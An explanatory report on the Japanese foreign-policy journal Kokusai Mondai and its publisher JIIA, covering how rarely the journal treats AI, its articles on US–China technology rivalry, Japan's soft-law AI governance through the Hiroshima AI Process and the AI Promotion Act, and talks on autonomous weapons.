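# Kokusai Mondai, the Journal of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, and Its Coverage of AI

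## The journal, its publisher and how often it writes about technology

*Kokusai Mondai* (国際問題, "International Affairs") is a Japanese-language journal of foreign policy. The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a think tank in Tokyo, has published it since 1960 and has released an issue every two months since 2021. Each issue has a single theme, such as India's rise or the law of the war in Gaza, and Japanese specialists write nearly all the articles.

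The journal rarely covers technology. JIIA published twelve issues between April 2023 and February 2025, containing 71 essays and articles. None of the titles mentions artificial intelligence, and only one names advanced technology as such. JIIA's own description of the journal doesn't name technology either, though its list of subjects is open-ended. In its annual report for fiscal 2023 (April 2023 to March 2024), *2023（令和 5）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2024), the institute describes empirical and explanatory papers by leading Japanese experts on timely themes in diplomacy, security, international politics and economics, international law "and so on".

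### JIIA and the Foreign Ministry

JIIA is a private foundation with public-interest status, and it calls itself the oldest Japanese think tank on diplomacy and security. The government funds much of its research. JIIA's *2024（令和 6）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2025), the annual report for fiscal 2024, describes three core subsidised projects, which cover security risks in the Asia-Pacific, economic security, and how domestic politics in the United States, China and Russia changes the international order. The Foreign Ministry has also paid JIIA since 2002 to run the secretariat of Japan's monitoring system for nuclear tests. In October 2024 JIIA added the "JIIA Platform", a programme with private companies that aims to draw up a national strategy within three years.

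Most of the terms a reader needs for the journal's technology articles come from the economic security project. *Economic security* is policy that protects a country's supply chains, infrastructure and key technologies from pressure by other states. JIIA's researchers look for Japan's chokepoints, which are supplies a rival could cut off, and for things that other countries cannot easily get from anywhere but Japan. *Geoeconomics* is the use of trade, investment and technology for strategic ends, and the study of that use. *Like-minded countries* (同志国) is the Japanese policy term for partners that share values and security interests, whether or not they are allies.

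Foreign Ministry officials are closely involved in this work. *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書（最終版）*, JIIA's report to the ministry on the second year of the economic security project, describes meetings with the ministry's economic security policy office to find out what policymakers need. Officials also observe the project's study groups. At an online session on quantum technology in March 2025, 26 of the 41 participants came from the ministry and six more from Japanese missions abroad. Before rearranging its study groups for fiscal 2024, JIIA applied to the funder and waited for approval. JIIA also records that it held one of its public webinars in fiscal 2023 at the ministry's request.

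Some of this work appears in the journal. JIIA lists No. 718, the India issue of April 2024, among the published results of the economic security project. It does not list No. 719, the geoeconomics issue published two months later, which would seem the more obvious choice. Masuo Chisako heads a subsidised study group on China and the seas. She wrote an article for No. 715 on China's police cooperation with developing countries, which JIIA counted among that project's timely outputs. Suzuki Kazuto, a University of Tokyo professor who leads JIIA's study group on advanced technology and security, wrote the opening essay of the geoeconomics issue.

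The journal's themes are likely to follow Japanese foreign policy quite closely, because JIIA takes some of its authors from groups whose questions the ministry helps to set, and it can present an issue of the journal as a result of a grant. Calling this editorial control would be an exaggeration. In the chapters on the journal in its two annual reports, JIIA mentions no ministry role in choosing themes or reading drafts, but this is weak evidence, because it doesn't explain there who does choose the themes.

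The journal's authors do not necessarily agree with that policy. In No. 716, on Japan's new national security strategy and international law, Tanaka Sayoko asks in her subtitle whether using the planned "counterstrike capability" would amount to an illegal pre-emptive attack, as a critic of the strategy would charge. The subtitle does not reveal her answer, but she was evidently free to raise the question.

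### How an issue works, and how to read one

JIIA builds each issue around a single theme, called the *focus* (焦点). An *opening essay* (巻頭エッセイ) introduces the theme, four or five articles cover parts of it, and an English summary closes the issue. The focus of the June 2024 issue, No. 719, was the changing US-led order and geoeconomics. Suzuki wrote the opening essay, and the articles covered climate security, US–China rivalry over advanced science and technology, world trade and value chains, and the geoeconomics of the Indo-Pacific.

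The editors sometimes add a piece outside the theme. No. 719 has a special contribution on divisions inside the United States, and No. 722, on law and the Israel–Palestine conflict, has an article on the right to protect ships in the Red Sea. The April issues of 2023 and 2024 included records of JIIA's annual conference, the Tokyo Global Dialogue.

JIIA holds a webinar in the month after each issue appears. The writer of the opening essay moderates, and contributors on the theme explain their arguments. Registrations averaged 119 per webinar in fiscal 2023 and 223 in fiscal 2024. The geoeconomics webinar of July 2024 drew the most, 268, but the one on refugees and migration drew 252, so this is weak evidence of special interest in technology. These figures don't show how many people watched. JIIA's record of the final webinar, the March 2025 discussion of China, mistakenly lists the moderator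 and speakers from the previous year's Russia panel.

On an older English page, *Kokusai Mondai (International Affairs)*, JIIA describes publishing ten online issues a year around 2010, with double issues for January–February and July–August. The journal moved to six issues a year in fiscal 2021. The numbering fits this change, since counting ten issues a year from No. 597 in December 2010 puts No. 700 in April 2021, when the new schedule began. Most issues can therefore be dated from their number alone.

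Reading the articles takes Japanese. For everyone else there are the English summaries, which JIIA collects on a current index page, also called JIIA's *Kokusai Mondai (International Affairs)*. The entries give the ISSN (1881-0500), the issue number and the month, but no theme and no authors, so a reader has to know the number first. For April 2023 to February 2025 the two annual reports supply it, since JIIA prints every title and author there in Japanese. From October 2009 the institute also posted some articles that their authors had written in English, among them three on the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in No. 585. (The older page misprints that number as 858.)

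Around 2010, anyone could read the newest articles free for a month, after which JIIA moved them to a page for members. In 2026 its website had the opening essay of No. 730 as a PDF, but it is unclear whether the issue's other articles were also open. Readers without a membership may be able to read only the summaries.

Readers can also easily confuse *Kokusai Mondai* with JIIA's other publications. JIIA's *List of Research Findings* includes the summaries alongside articles from *Japan Review*, a separate JIIA journal in English. Nakamura Kimitake's December 2025 article on how states depend on one another for advanced technological infrastructure appeared in *Japan Review*, though a reader interested in technology might expect to find it in *Kokusai Mondai*. AJISS-Commentary, which JIIA runs with two other Japanese institutes and sends to experts abroad, is also a separate publication.

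### Counting titles

The count below includes opening essays, articles and special contributions, but not conference records, webinar notices or summaries. There are 36 titles for fiscal 2023 and 35 for fiscal 2024.

| Issue | Focus | Titles on technology | Webinar registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 712, April 2023 | US midterm elections | none | 127 |
| No. 713, June 2023 | ASEAN integration | digital transformation and financial start-ups | 92 |
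| No. 714, August 2023 | Diplomacy of developing countries | none | 103 |
| No. 715, October 2023 | Security strategy after the Ukraine war | none | 144 |
| No. 716, December 2023 | Japan's security strategy and international law | active cyber defence; space security | 124 |
| No. 717, February 2024 | Russia and the Ukraine war | none | 126 |
| No. 718, April 2024 | India and the Global South | none | 186 |
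| No. 719, June 2024 | US-led order and geoeconomics | US–China rivalry over advanced science and technology | 268 |
| No. 720, August 2024 | Refugees and migration | none | 252 |
| No. 721, October 2024 | The EU after its elections | none | 202 |
| No. 722, December 2024 | Law and the Israel–Palestine conflict | none | 203 |
| No. 723, February 2025 | China's foreign and security policy | none | 224 |

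No title in either year mentions AI, autonomous weapons, semiconductors or data. One title, Kurosaki Masahiro's (黒﨑将広) in No. 716, concerns the international law of active cyber defence, and another, Sunami Atsushi's (角南篤) in No. 719, mentions advanced technology. A generous count would also include the article on digital transformation in Southeast Asia and Aoki Setsuko's (青木節子) on space security, for a total of four titles out of 71.

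All four appeared in issues with an economic or legal slant, probably because a technology article fits naturally into an issue on security law or trade. Half of the twelve issues focus on a single country or regional bloc, and the articles in such an issue tend to be divided among its elections, economy and neighbours. Of those six issues, only the one on ASEAN, which is largely about economics, included a technology title.

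The evidence for other years is much less complete. JIIA's older page gives the themes of fifteen issues, Nos. 583 to 597 (July 2009 to December 2010). They range from piracy and Iran to world population, and none is about AI, cyber security or any other technology in the list above, unless nuclear weapons count. The closest is No. 587, on the evolution of the laws of war. The page gives no article titles except those of the three English articles in No. 585, so any of these issues could include a paper on, say, cyber attacks that the page doesn't show.

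The index lists Nos. 724 to 729 (April 2025 to February 2026) by number and month only, so their articles on technology cannot be counted from it. No. 730 (April 2026) opens with an essay on nuclear weapons, in which Akiyama (2026) warns that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference could fail for the third time in a row and proposes modest guardrails, such as voluntary warhead limits and crisis channels, to limit the damage.

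That leaves a gap of 114 issues, Nos. 598 to 711, between January 2011 and March 2023, the years in which AI became a subject of foreign policy. The zero count for AI therefore covers only two fiscal years and does not show that the journal has never published on the subject.

Titles are also an imprecise guide to content. An article on Japan's security strategy may discuss AI at length, and Masuo's article on the spread of Chinese-style policing may well cover surveillance technology. The phrase "advanced science and technology" in Sunami's title could refer to chips or quantum computing rather than AI. The count does measure which subjects JIIA and its authors chose to put forward, and AI was never one of them in these two years.

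JIIA also addresses technology in its work outside the journal. In July 2019 it added "science and technology" to the name of its disarmament centre, citing the growing effect of new technologies on security. In fiscal 2023 the centre ran a webinar series on economic and technology security. JIIA reports that members of its China study group discussed how generative AI systems in China refuse questions or give political answers. One of the fourteen chapters of its *Strategic Outlook 2025* covers AI and drones, and its January 2025 conference included a session on emerging technology and modern warfare.

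So the gap in the journal's coverage is unlikely to reflect a lack of interest at JIIA. It seems more likely that JIIA divides the work between the journal and its other formats, though it does not say so. Short comments, closed study groups and webinars can take up a new technology within weeks, whereas an issue of *Kokusai Mondai* needs a theme broad enough for five or six specialists.

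## US–China technology competition in the journal, from 2019 to 2026

The journal's fullest account of the technology contest between the United States and China is No. 719, the geoeconomics issue of June 2024. In 2019, JIIA had asked, without answering, whether Japan should build its technology supply chains only with countries that share its values. In No. 719, Sunami Atsushi writes as though governments have largely answered yes to this question. The other contributors are less sure, and some of Sunami's own evidence suggests otherwise.

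### JIIA's strategic reports for 2019 to 2021

JIIA publishes an annual strategic report separately from the journal. In the technology chapter for 2019, *技術争覇時代の日本の選択* ("Japan's choices in an age of technological rivalry"), it explains why governments compete over technology. A lead in technology can become a lead in weapons, and a government that controls a chokepoint can demand concessions. JIIA saw China's drive to make its own chips partly as an attempt to escape such pressure from the United States. AI could also help authoritarian governments stay in power by monitoring citizens with face recognition and steering public opinion with speech and translation software. JIIA noted claims that foreign buyers were using exported systems in the same way.

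In JIIA's view, Japan had to choose between keeping its value chains within the liberal international order and continuing to cooperate with states that wanted a different order. JIIA did not pick either option, but it warned that following the United States in cutting technological ties with China could slow Japan's own innovation.

A year later, in *新型コロナと技術争覇の新常態*, JIIA judged that the age of overwhelming American superiority was ending. It mentioned, but did not endorse, the idea of an advanced-technology ecosystem among democracies. It also described an early case of a restriction that threatened to hurt the country imposing it. The United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on an export control list in May 2019. In June 2020 it let American firms supply some technology to Huawei again for work on international standards, apparently because it feared those firms would otherwise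 fall behind in setting the rules for 5G mobile networks.

By the time of the 2021 chapter, *拡大する米中の技術覇権競争*, US export controls were clearly hurting Chinese technology companies. Huawei launched a phone without 5G, the chipmaker SMIC struggled to get lithography machines from the Netherlands, and JIIA expected China to miss its target of 75% self-sufficiency in chips by 2030. But the US Commerce Department had approved licences worth more than $100 billion for exports to the two companies in five months. JIIA concluded that the US and Chinese economies had not fully decoupled, and it urged the Japanese government to adopt a flexible and balanced policy.

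JIIA produced those chapters itself, but its journal covered other themes shortly afterwards. According to JIIA's list of back issues, the four issues from August 2022 to February 2023 dealt with population decline in emerging countries, the war in Ukraine (twice) and Xi Jinping's government.

### Sunami's argument in No. 719

In its notice for the webinar on No. 719, JIIA asked how the struggle over advanced science and technology was changing the international order, and how companies would weigh the cost of rearranging their supply chains. Sunami addressed the first question. He heads the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo and sat on the government's expert panel on economic security legislation, so he is close to the policy he describes. Aoki Setsuko, who wrote on space security for No. 716, chaired that panel.

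Sunami's article, *先端科学技術をめぐる米中覇権争いと新たな国際秩序の形成*, depends on "techno-hegemony", a concept he takes from the economists Richard Nelson and Gavin Wright. A country can lead the technology of its age if its universities produce new technology and pass it on to industry, and if it can manufacture on a mass scale. Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan have all met these conditions. Sunami thinks China meets them now, because its best universities are among the world's strongest and foreign companies spent decades moving production there. He rules out Russia, which is strong in space and nuclear technology but cannot manufacture on a mass scale.

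Sunami seems to imply that if China can take the lead, whatever it learns from Japanese or American laboratories may help it do so. Most of the technologies are also dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Sunami describes how Beijing is opening its defence industry to civilian firms so that commercial inventions reach the armed forces faster.

#### Economic security and economic statecraft

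Economic statecraft is the use of economic means to change what another state does. Sunami traces the academic idea to David Baldwin's 1985 book *Economic Statecraft*. He attended Baldwin's lectures at Columbia University and came away thinking that successes were few and hard to prove. His current example is the sanctions on Russia. They send a clear signal when many countries join but expose divisions when some refuse, and the longer they last, the harder it is to hold the group together. Cutting off Russian researchers has also damaged research in the Arctic, where much of the observation of climate change takes place.

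Japanese economic security policy is broader. It has four pillars: supply chains for critical goods, advance screening of equipment in core infrastructure, public and private development of advanced technology, and secrecy for sensitive patents. Most of this concerns Japan's own economy rather than the behaviour of other governments. Sunami thinks the law matters less for these pillars than for the principle behind them, that the state may intervene in any economic activity when national survival is at stake. He adds that other countries will not take Japan seriously as a partner unless it has technologies they want.

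#### Research security and like-minded countries

In 2024 Japan's parliament passed a security clearance law, which limits sensitive economic information to people the government has vetted. Sunami welcomes it mainly because it will make joint development with other countries easier. Research security would go further. It is supposed to protect the whole research community, whereas existing rules on research integrity govern the conduct of individual scientists, and so it will shape which countries and companies can work together. American officials were still designing the rules when Sunami wrote. He thought Japan would eventually face the same demands, but he gives few details and does not say whether Japanese universities should expect checks on funding, staff or foreign students.

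Sunami writes that people used to regard science as the common property of humanity. He says advanced technology now has such large effects on society that a different view is becoming mainstream, which is that only states with shared values should hold it and that they should keep the results from institutions and companies elsewhere. He compares the mood to American fear after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

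This argument is thin. Sunami cites neither a survey nor an opponent on the point, and a mainstream view can be wrong. He does have evidence that the two governments were moving in this direction. In April 2024 Prime Minister Kishida and President Biden promised closer cooperation on AI, quantum technology, fusion and space. The clearance law followed, and Washington was planning its research rules. But he hardly discusses whether restriction works.

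#### Where AI comes in

AI is Sunami's clearest example of the race. By his figures, China publishes more AI papers than the United States but ranks second to it in AI patent applications. JIIA's 2020 chapter mentions a view that China was already first, so the ranking seems to depend on the source. The Chinese government can use personal data for national purposes and direct research money centrally, and it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sunami nonetheless calls the American lead unshakeable for now because of US generative AI companies, and he describes China as the only country able to keep pace.

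Sunami also doubts that China's policy of technological self-reliance will work. China rose by importing foreign technology, selling worldwide and having its researchers join international networks. He believes that countries whose scientists write more papers with foreign colleagues generally produce more influential research, and he asks how far China can get without such collaboration.

If closing off hurts Chinese science, it should hurt Japanese and American science too, and Sunami never addresses this. He could plausibly reply that a group containing the United States, Europe and Japan loses less by closing itself off than a single country does. But the group would be excluding China, which by his own count publishes the most AI research.

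JIIA's English summary is blunter than the original. It leaves out AI and the doubts about self-reliance. It refers to research security as a "research security clearance system", which confuses two separate policies. Where Sunami describes a view as becoming mainstream, the summary calls it "the prevailing view at present".

#### What changed after 2021

Much of Sunami's article in No. 719 came from an earlier paper, *技術報国日本のイノベーション戦略*, which he wrote for a December 2021 symposium of the National Institute for Defense Studies, a Japanese government institute, and finished in April 2022. He reused whole passages, including those on techno-hegemony, Baldwin and the four pillars. In the earlier paper, he does not discuss AI, research security or keeping technology within a like-minded group, and he does not question China's self-reliance. He reports that many people were urging caution on security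 clearance.

Sunami probably followed policy here rather than leading it, since much of the new material in 2024 describes what governments had done or announced since the earlier text. One small revision instead softened a claim. In the earlier text, Sunami recalls Baldwin telling students that economic statecraft had no successes. In the 2024 text, he says only that the lectures gave him the impression that it had few.

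### Where the other contributors differ

Suzuki Kazuto is much more critical of the United States. In his opening essay, *ルールに基づく国際秩序の動揺と地経学の台頭*, he describes geoeconomic power as the ability to make others depend on you while depending little on them. The Arab oil producers could cut off oil in 1973, but they depended so heavily on other countries for everything else that they could not keep up the pressure. China now restricts trade to punish governments that displease it. The United States also uses tariffs and chip export controls as tools of influence, and under both Trump and Biden it adopted protectionist measures that fit badly with World Trade Organization rules.

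Suzuki does not think Japan can win this contest. Japan trails the United States and China in AI and quantum computing, so it is not indispensable to anyone in those fields, and he would rather it strengthen what it does well, such as materials and machine tools. Above all, he wants Japan to preserve the rules, without the great powers if necessary, as it did when it rescued the Trans-Pacific trade agreement after the United States withdrew. Sunami expects Japan to match measures that Washington designs, while Suzuki wants it to avoid being drawn into the conflict between the two powers.

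Suzuki and Sunami also differ on statecraft. Two months earlier, Suzuki had written a briefing, *経済安全保障から地経学へ*, for the Institute of Geoeconomics, which he directs. In it, he wrote that Japanese economic security had begun as a defensive idea and was now becoming offensive as well. If he is right, Sunami's distinction between economic security and economic statecraft is becoming less clear.

Terada (2024) uses the term *institutional similarity* for the kind of grouping that Sunami describes, in which partners have comparable laws and political systems. Companies used to build supply chains around *geographic proximity*, along with low wages and tariffs. Governments are now pushing them towards such partners and paying part of the extra cost from public budgets. Terada, a professor at Doshisha University, separates "hard" geoeconomics, such as trade bans and debt traps, from the "soft" kind,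 which works slowly through rules and infrastructure. He expects state intervention to achieve more through the soft kind, because companies are reluctant to give up profits in China even when Washington asks its allies to copy its chip controls.

Members of like-minded groups can also diverge on policy, as Terada's account of digital trade shows. The United States had long promoted the free flow of data across borders, but the Biden administration withdrew its support for such rules in the face of opposition from the left of the Democratic Party before the 2024 election. Vietnam has a law requiring local storage of data, even though it belongs to the Trans-Pacific agreement, which forbids governments to impose this requirement. Terada warns that if members excuse Vietnam, China could ask for the same treatment when it negotiates to join.

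The economist Tomiura Eiichi, who heads a government-backed research institute on trade and industry, comes closest to weighing the economic losses from controls on advanced technology in *米中新冷戦に向かう世界貿易とGVCの組み替え* (2024). He accepts that security naturally requires such controls, but he wants someone to check that they do not go too far. He points out that US–China trade had fallen across the board, not only in controlled goods. Over the long run, he worries most about a less visible loss, because people who stop exchanging information innovate less, which slows growth.

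Outsiders cannot judge whether a control is excessive, because the reasons for it are secret. Tomiura therefore wants a mechanism inside government that balances the needs of industry against those of defence. Sunami also mentions balance and the need to consult business, but proposes no such mechanism.

Tomiura also does not think companies should bring production home. About as many Japanese firms reported supply disruptions inside Japan as in China, and concentrating factories in Japan is risky because the country expects another huge earthquake. He favours spreading production across several countries, with simple work going wherever it is cheap and sensitive work going where the law is reliable. Even this is difficult because so much production depends on China. Ordinary trade figures show that China is the largest foreign supplier of parts and materials to about 60% of American manufacturing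 industries. When economists also trace the suppliers' own suppliers, China is the largest for every industry except pharmaceuticals.

### What the gap between Chinese and American models shows

Sunami's judgement that only China could keep pace in AI has held up well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

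Three months is a reasonable figure for the best case, but other estimates are also defensible. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. At the other extreme, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model ranked second on one index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

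So restrictions have not kept Chinese developers far behind in the models they release, but this doesn't show that the restrictions failed, because nobody knows where Chinese laboratories would be with free access to American chips. They might be level or ahead. The gap also developed under controls that were loose, as the licences of 2020 and 2021 show, and that have kept changing. More recently, 이, 황 and 안 (2026), in *경제안보 Review*, a publication of a South Korean foreign ministry centre, covered Washington's decision to allow exports of the H200, an advanced AI chip, and to put a tariff on it.

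The gap in benchmark scores also measures only part of what chip controls are meant to achieve. Benchmark scores don't show how many chips a country can make, how many users it can serve, or what its armed forces can do with a model. The comparison also leaves out models that companies don't release. Most importantly, chip controls are a different policy from research security, so a gap in scores cannot show whether keeping Chinese scientists out of Japanese laboratories would protect anything.

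Even so, the figures weaken Sunami's apparent assumption that the like-minded countries hold the valuable results and China wants them. A Chinese company is ahead of Amazon in downloadable models and gives its work away, so a ban on exchange in both directions would deprive Japanese and American developers of something useful. And if Chinese developers can match a leading model within months, withholding an ordinary AI research result would not delay them much. Restriction seems easier to justify for equipment that takes many years to copy, such as the lithography machines that SMIC lacked in 2021.

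The economist Todo Yasuyuki takes a middle position in *経済安全保障とサプライチェーンの強靭性*, a review of research on supply chains. He accepts the preference for friendly countries, but wants joint research with a wide range of them and an open, competitive industrial policy. This would preserve more of the exchange that Tomiura values than a small, closed group would, though it would presumably still exclude Chinese science.

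### The issues of 2025 and 2026

Sunami's scheme depends on the United States being willing to share. By August 2025, Kanehara Nobukatsu, an executive director at Sunami's foundation, was worried about this. In *揺らぐ世界秩序と日韓両国の責任*, the opening essay of No. 726, he lists President Trump's "America First" policy alongside China's military build-up and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as forces shaking the liberal order. He notes that the United States now accounts for only a quarter of the world economy and that its allies must carry more of the burden.

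In Northeast Asia that means Japan and South Korea, and Kanehara's proposals for both are military. Kanehara proposes that Japan begin talks with Washington on the operational use of nuclear weapons, welcome American submarine-launched nuclear cruise missiles when they return to service, and station land-based nuclear missiles on its outlying islands if they become available. Kanehara also proposes that South Korea let American forces use their bases there in a war over Taiwan.

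Technology comes up only in passing. Kanehara accuses China of violating intellectual property rights and merging civilian with military industry, and he suspects Russia of passing nuclear and missile technology to North Korea. He does not mention AI. Akiyama's essay in No. 730 is about nuclear weapons too, but two opening essays are too few to show that the journal has dropped the subject.

JIIA still covers US–China technology competition outside the journal. *Economic Security* (2026), a chapter of its latest strategic outlook, lists AI, quantum computing and biotechnology among the foundations of economic strength, together with steel and shipbuilding. It also notes that the Trump administration has not fully committed to a hard line on China. *Economic security has become central to America's National Security Strategy*, from Suzuki's Institute of Geoeconomics, argues that China has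 built up both self-sufficiency and indispensability while the United States has lagged. Japan's ruling party set the same two goals for Japan in 2020.

The Japanese government is still looking for the balance that Tomiura wanted. In April 2026 the trade ministry asked in *対外経済政策を巡る最近の動向* how one trade strategy could support both the free trade that Japan promotes in the Indo-Pacific and the self-sufficiency needed for economic security.

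## International AI rules and military AI, from 2023 to 2026

In No. 719, Suzuki advised Japan to defend international rules because it cannot win a contest of technological power. The Japanese government has also tried to help write the rules for AI. In 2023 it used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which sought agreement on voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Kokusai Mondai* is not known to have published an article on this process, AI regulation or autonomous weapons. Japanese specialists have debated these subjects in reports for American think tanks, at JIIA's conference, in JIIA's annual outlooks and in the Foreign Ministry's magazine.

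### How the Hiroshima AI Process works

Japan had already raised the subject at the G7 in 2016, when Takaichi Sanae, then internal affairs minister and later prime minister, proposed eight principles for AI research, including transparency, safety and controllability. In *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) finds that the principles the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 reflect Takaichi's. Yoshinaga teaches at Keio University and wrote the commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank.

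The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023, and their digital ministers endorsed its main package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December. Habuka describes the package in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. It consists of an OECD study of risks and opportunities, a set of guiding principles, a code of conduct, and joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. Twelve principles apply to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI. The one on responsible use does not appear in the code for developers, so the code has eleven points. Developers should:

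1. test systems for risks throughout their life, for example by *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its faults;
2. watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, and let users and outsiders report them;
3. publish what their systems can do and where they fall short;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers;
5. disclose their policies on governance, risk management and privacy;
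6. protect critical components against attack;
7. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content;
8. give priority to research on safety and on risks to democracy, human rights and vulnerable groups;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. contribute to international technical standards;
11. check the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

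These points are broad. Habuka summarises the aim of risk management as reducing risk to a level the relevant stakeholders find acceptable, which leaves a developer a lot of room to decide when it has done enough. The G7 also avoided strictly defining "the most advanced AI systems", probably to allow for later advances.

In May 2024 Prime Minister Kishida announced a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, that support the principles and the code. By October 2025 the group had 58 members, according to Yoshinaga. The process also has a reporting framework, through which developers describe how they apply the code.

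Habuka argued in 2024 that G7 rules would reach most of the industry, because most companies developing advanced AI were based in G7 countries. This argument is weaker in 2026, because the leading open-weight model comes from a company in China, which is not in the G7. China did, however, endorse the Bletchley Declaration, a broader statement on AI from a summit in Britain in November 2023.

It is hard to tell whether the process was still growing in late 2026. In CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), Ichikawa reported concern about whether the G7 could keep cooperating on AI governance. At the Paris summit of February 2025, US Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation and Britain had refused to sign the declaration. Ichikawa still thought Japan was neutral enough to broker a consensus between the United States and the EU. JIIA does not mention the process in its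 *Strategic Outlook 2026*. This may mean the process has become less of a priority, though a single omission is weak evidence of that.

### Japan's case for soft law

The Hiroshima code is *soft law* (guidance that is not legally binding), which Japan also relies on at home. Ichikawa attributes this partly to culture. The Japanese public is less afraid than Western publics that AI will threaten humanity's survival, so there is little demand for strict rules in advance. Such rules are also hard to enact in Japan's legal system, and Ichikawa thinks their rigidity would hold back innovation.

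A calm public helps to explain why Japan has few binding rules on AI, but it doesn't show that Japan needs fewer, because AI could be just as dangerous in a country where people are relaxed about it.

Abroad, Japan wants *interoperability*, meaning that countries keep different laws but agree on enough core principles for a company to follow several sets of rules without duplicating its work. According to Ichikawa, Japan tries to get other countries to agree because it can't set standards through market power alone, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the European Union can. Ichikawa thinks Japan's AI strategy is aimed more at interoperability than at reducing risks at home. In early 2024 the ruling party proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the party mainly wanted to spare Japan criticism for lacking a law.

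The law that parliament passed in May 2025, the AI Promotion Act, was milder. It took full effect on 1 September, though Ichikawa writes that it took effect on the day it passed. Habuka explains how the law works in *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* (CSIS, 2025). A new headquarters under the prime minister drafts a national AI plan. Companies, research institutes and citizens are required only to make an effort to help carry out the government's policies, and they face no penalties if they don't. The government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can respond with guidance, advice or new legislation. Habuka suggests that it could use the Hiroshima reporting framework when it investigates advanced models. A company that breaks an existing law, such as copyright law, still faces the penalties in that law.

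Japan differs from the European Union mostly in when enforcement begins. A European provider of a high-risk system can break the law simply by failing to set up a risk management system or write the required documentation. Japan's guidelines for business recommend much the same steps, but enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. Japan's approach seems reasonable for a faulty credit-scoring tool, since regulators can find the harm and correct it. It is poorly suited to irreversible harm, which Ichikawa says worries the Japanese public less than it worries Westerners.

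Habuka contrasts Japan more sharply with the United States. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan calls for removing references to diversity and climate change from a federal risk framework. The administration also wants allies to adopt its standards, whereas Japan wants rules that work between countries with different values.

Habuka's emphasis has changed here. The 2024 report described the G7 members' shared democratic values as one advantage over larger bodies such as the United Nations. A process that relies on common values differs somewhat from one that assumes participants' values differ. The two are compatible if the common values are few and general, but agreeing on such values achieves less.

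### Whether companies follow rules without penalties

Habuka accepts that soft law doesn't guarantee compliance, but argues that a voluntary code can still have legal effects. Companies can refer to the code in contracts, courts can consider it when deciding who is liable for harm, and governments can copy it into their laws. A developer that expects this has a reason to comply early.

Yoshinaga relies more on how Japanese business works. A company that ignores a guideline risks damage to its reputation, loss of government support and stricter rules later, and a foreign company risks tighter oversight. Leading companies often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, so they are implicitly committed to the result. She says many technology companies were already following the three earlier guidelines that the government merged into its *AI Guidelines for Business* in April 2024, but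 she gives no figures.

This is plausible for a Japanese electronics company that deals with the same ministries every year, but less so for an American or Chinese developer, for which Japan is one market among many. The threat of stricter rules also has to be credible, but Yoshinaga quotes Prime Minister Ishiba's hope that the new act would make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI.

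Ichikawa concedes more than the other two, saying that guidelines reduce only unintentional risks, mainly at large companies, because they often don't reach small firms and malicious actors won't follow them. Ichikawa also doubts that the government has the staff to carry out the act. Even a regulator that only gives advice needs people who can tell whether a model is safe, but Japanese civil servants generally stay for life, and few outside two ministries know much about AI.

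Yoshinaga also replies that Japan has binding rules for particular uses. High-speed trading firms must register and manage their risks, online platforms must meet standards of fairness and transparency, and highly automated driving is legal only under certain conditions. These rules are a fair answer to the charge that Japan is "hands-off". But two of her other examples, the amendments to the copyright and personal data laws, are binding laws that make it easier to train AI models and do not restrain developers.

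Japan's reform of its older regulations has a similar gap. By the end of May 2025, the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 rules it had targeted for requiring human work, such as visual inspection. Companies may now use AI for these tasks. Habuka points out that the government has not settled which systems are good enough or who is liable when one fails.

Yoshinaga accepts that the Japanese model depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger rules if companies do not behave responsibly. As AI becomes more autonomous, she would consider reviving the principle of controllability from Japan's earlier guidelines. She thinks binding international rules are unlikely because countries differ too much in their legal traditions, institutions and technology.

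### Autonomous weapons and military AI

One military use of AI is in *lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *自律型致死兵器システム（LAWS）に関する国際的な議論の現状*, Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2025) describes talks on these weapons since 2017 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In August 2024 the UN Secretary-General repeated his call for governments to conclude a binding agreement on them by 2026. Japan has submitted papers to the talks jointly with the United States, Britain, South Korea and others, and says it wants to balance humanitarian and security concerns.

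JIIA took up military AI more broadly at its Tokyo Global Dialogue conference in January 2025. JIIA's summary of the session, *The 6th Tokyo Global Dialogue Session 4*, does not name the speakers. They concluded that the spread of AI will not give any state lasting dominance. They pointed to the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, which kept developing new technologies. These sometimes gave one side an advantage but rarely upset the strategic balance on their own.

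The comparison works fairly well for the United States and China, since each can copy much of what the other does, as the short lag between their AI models suggests. But "rarely" allows for exceptions, and even a temporary lead could decide a war that began during that lead.

The Cold War comparison is much less reassuring for states without a large technology industry. The speakers also saw a risk that big advances in targeting and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance would widen the gap between states that have them and states that don't, making the world less secure.

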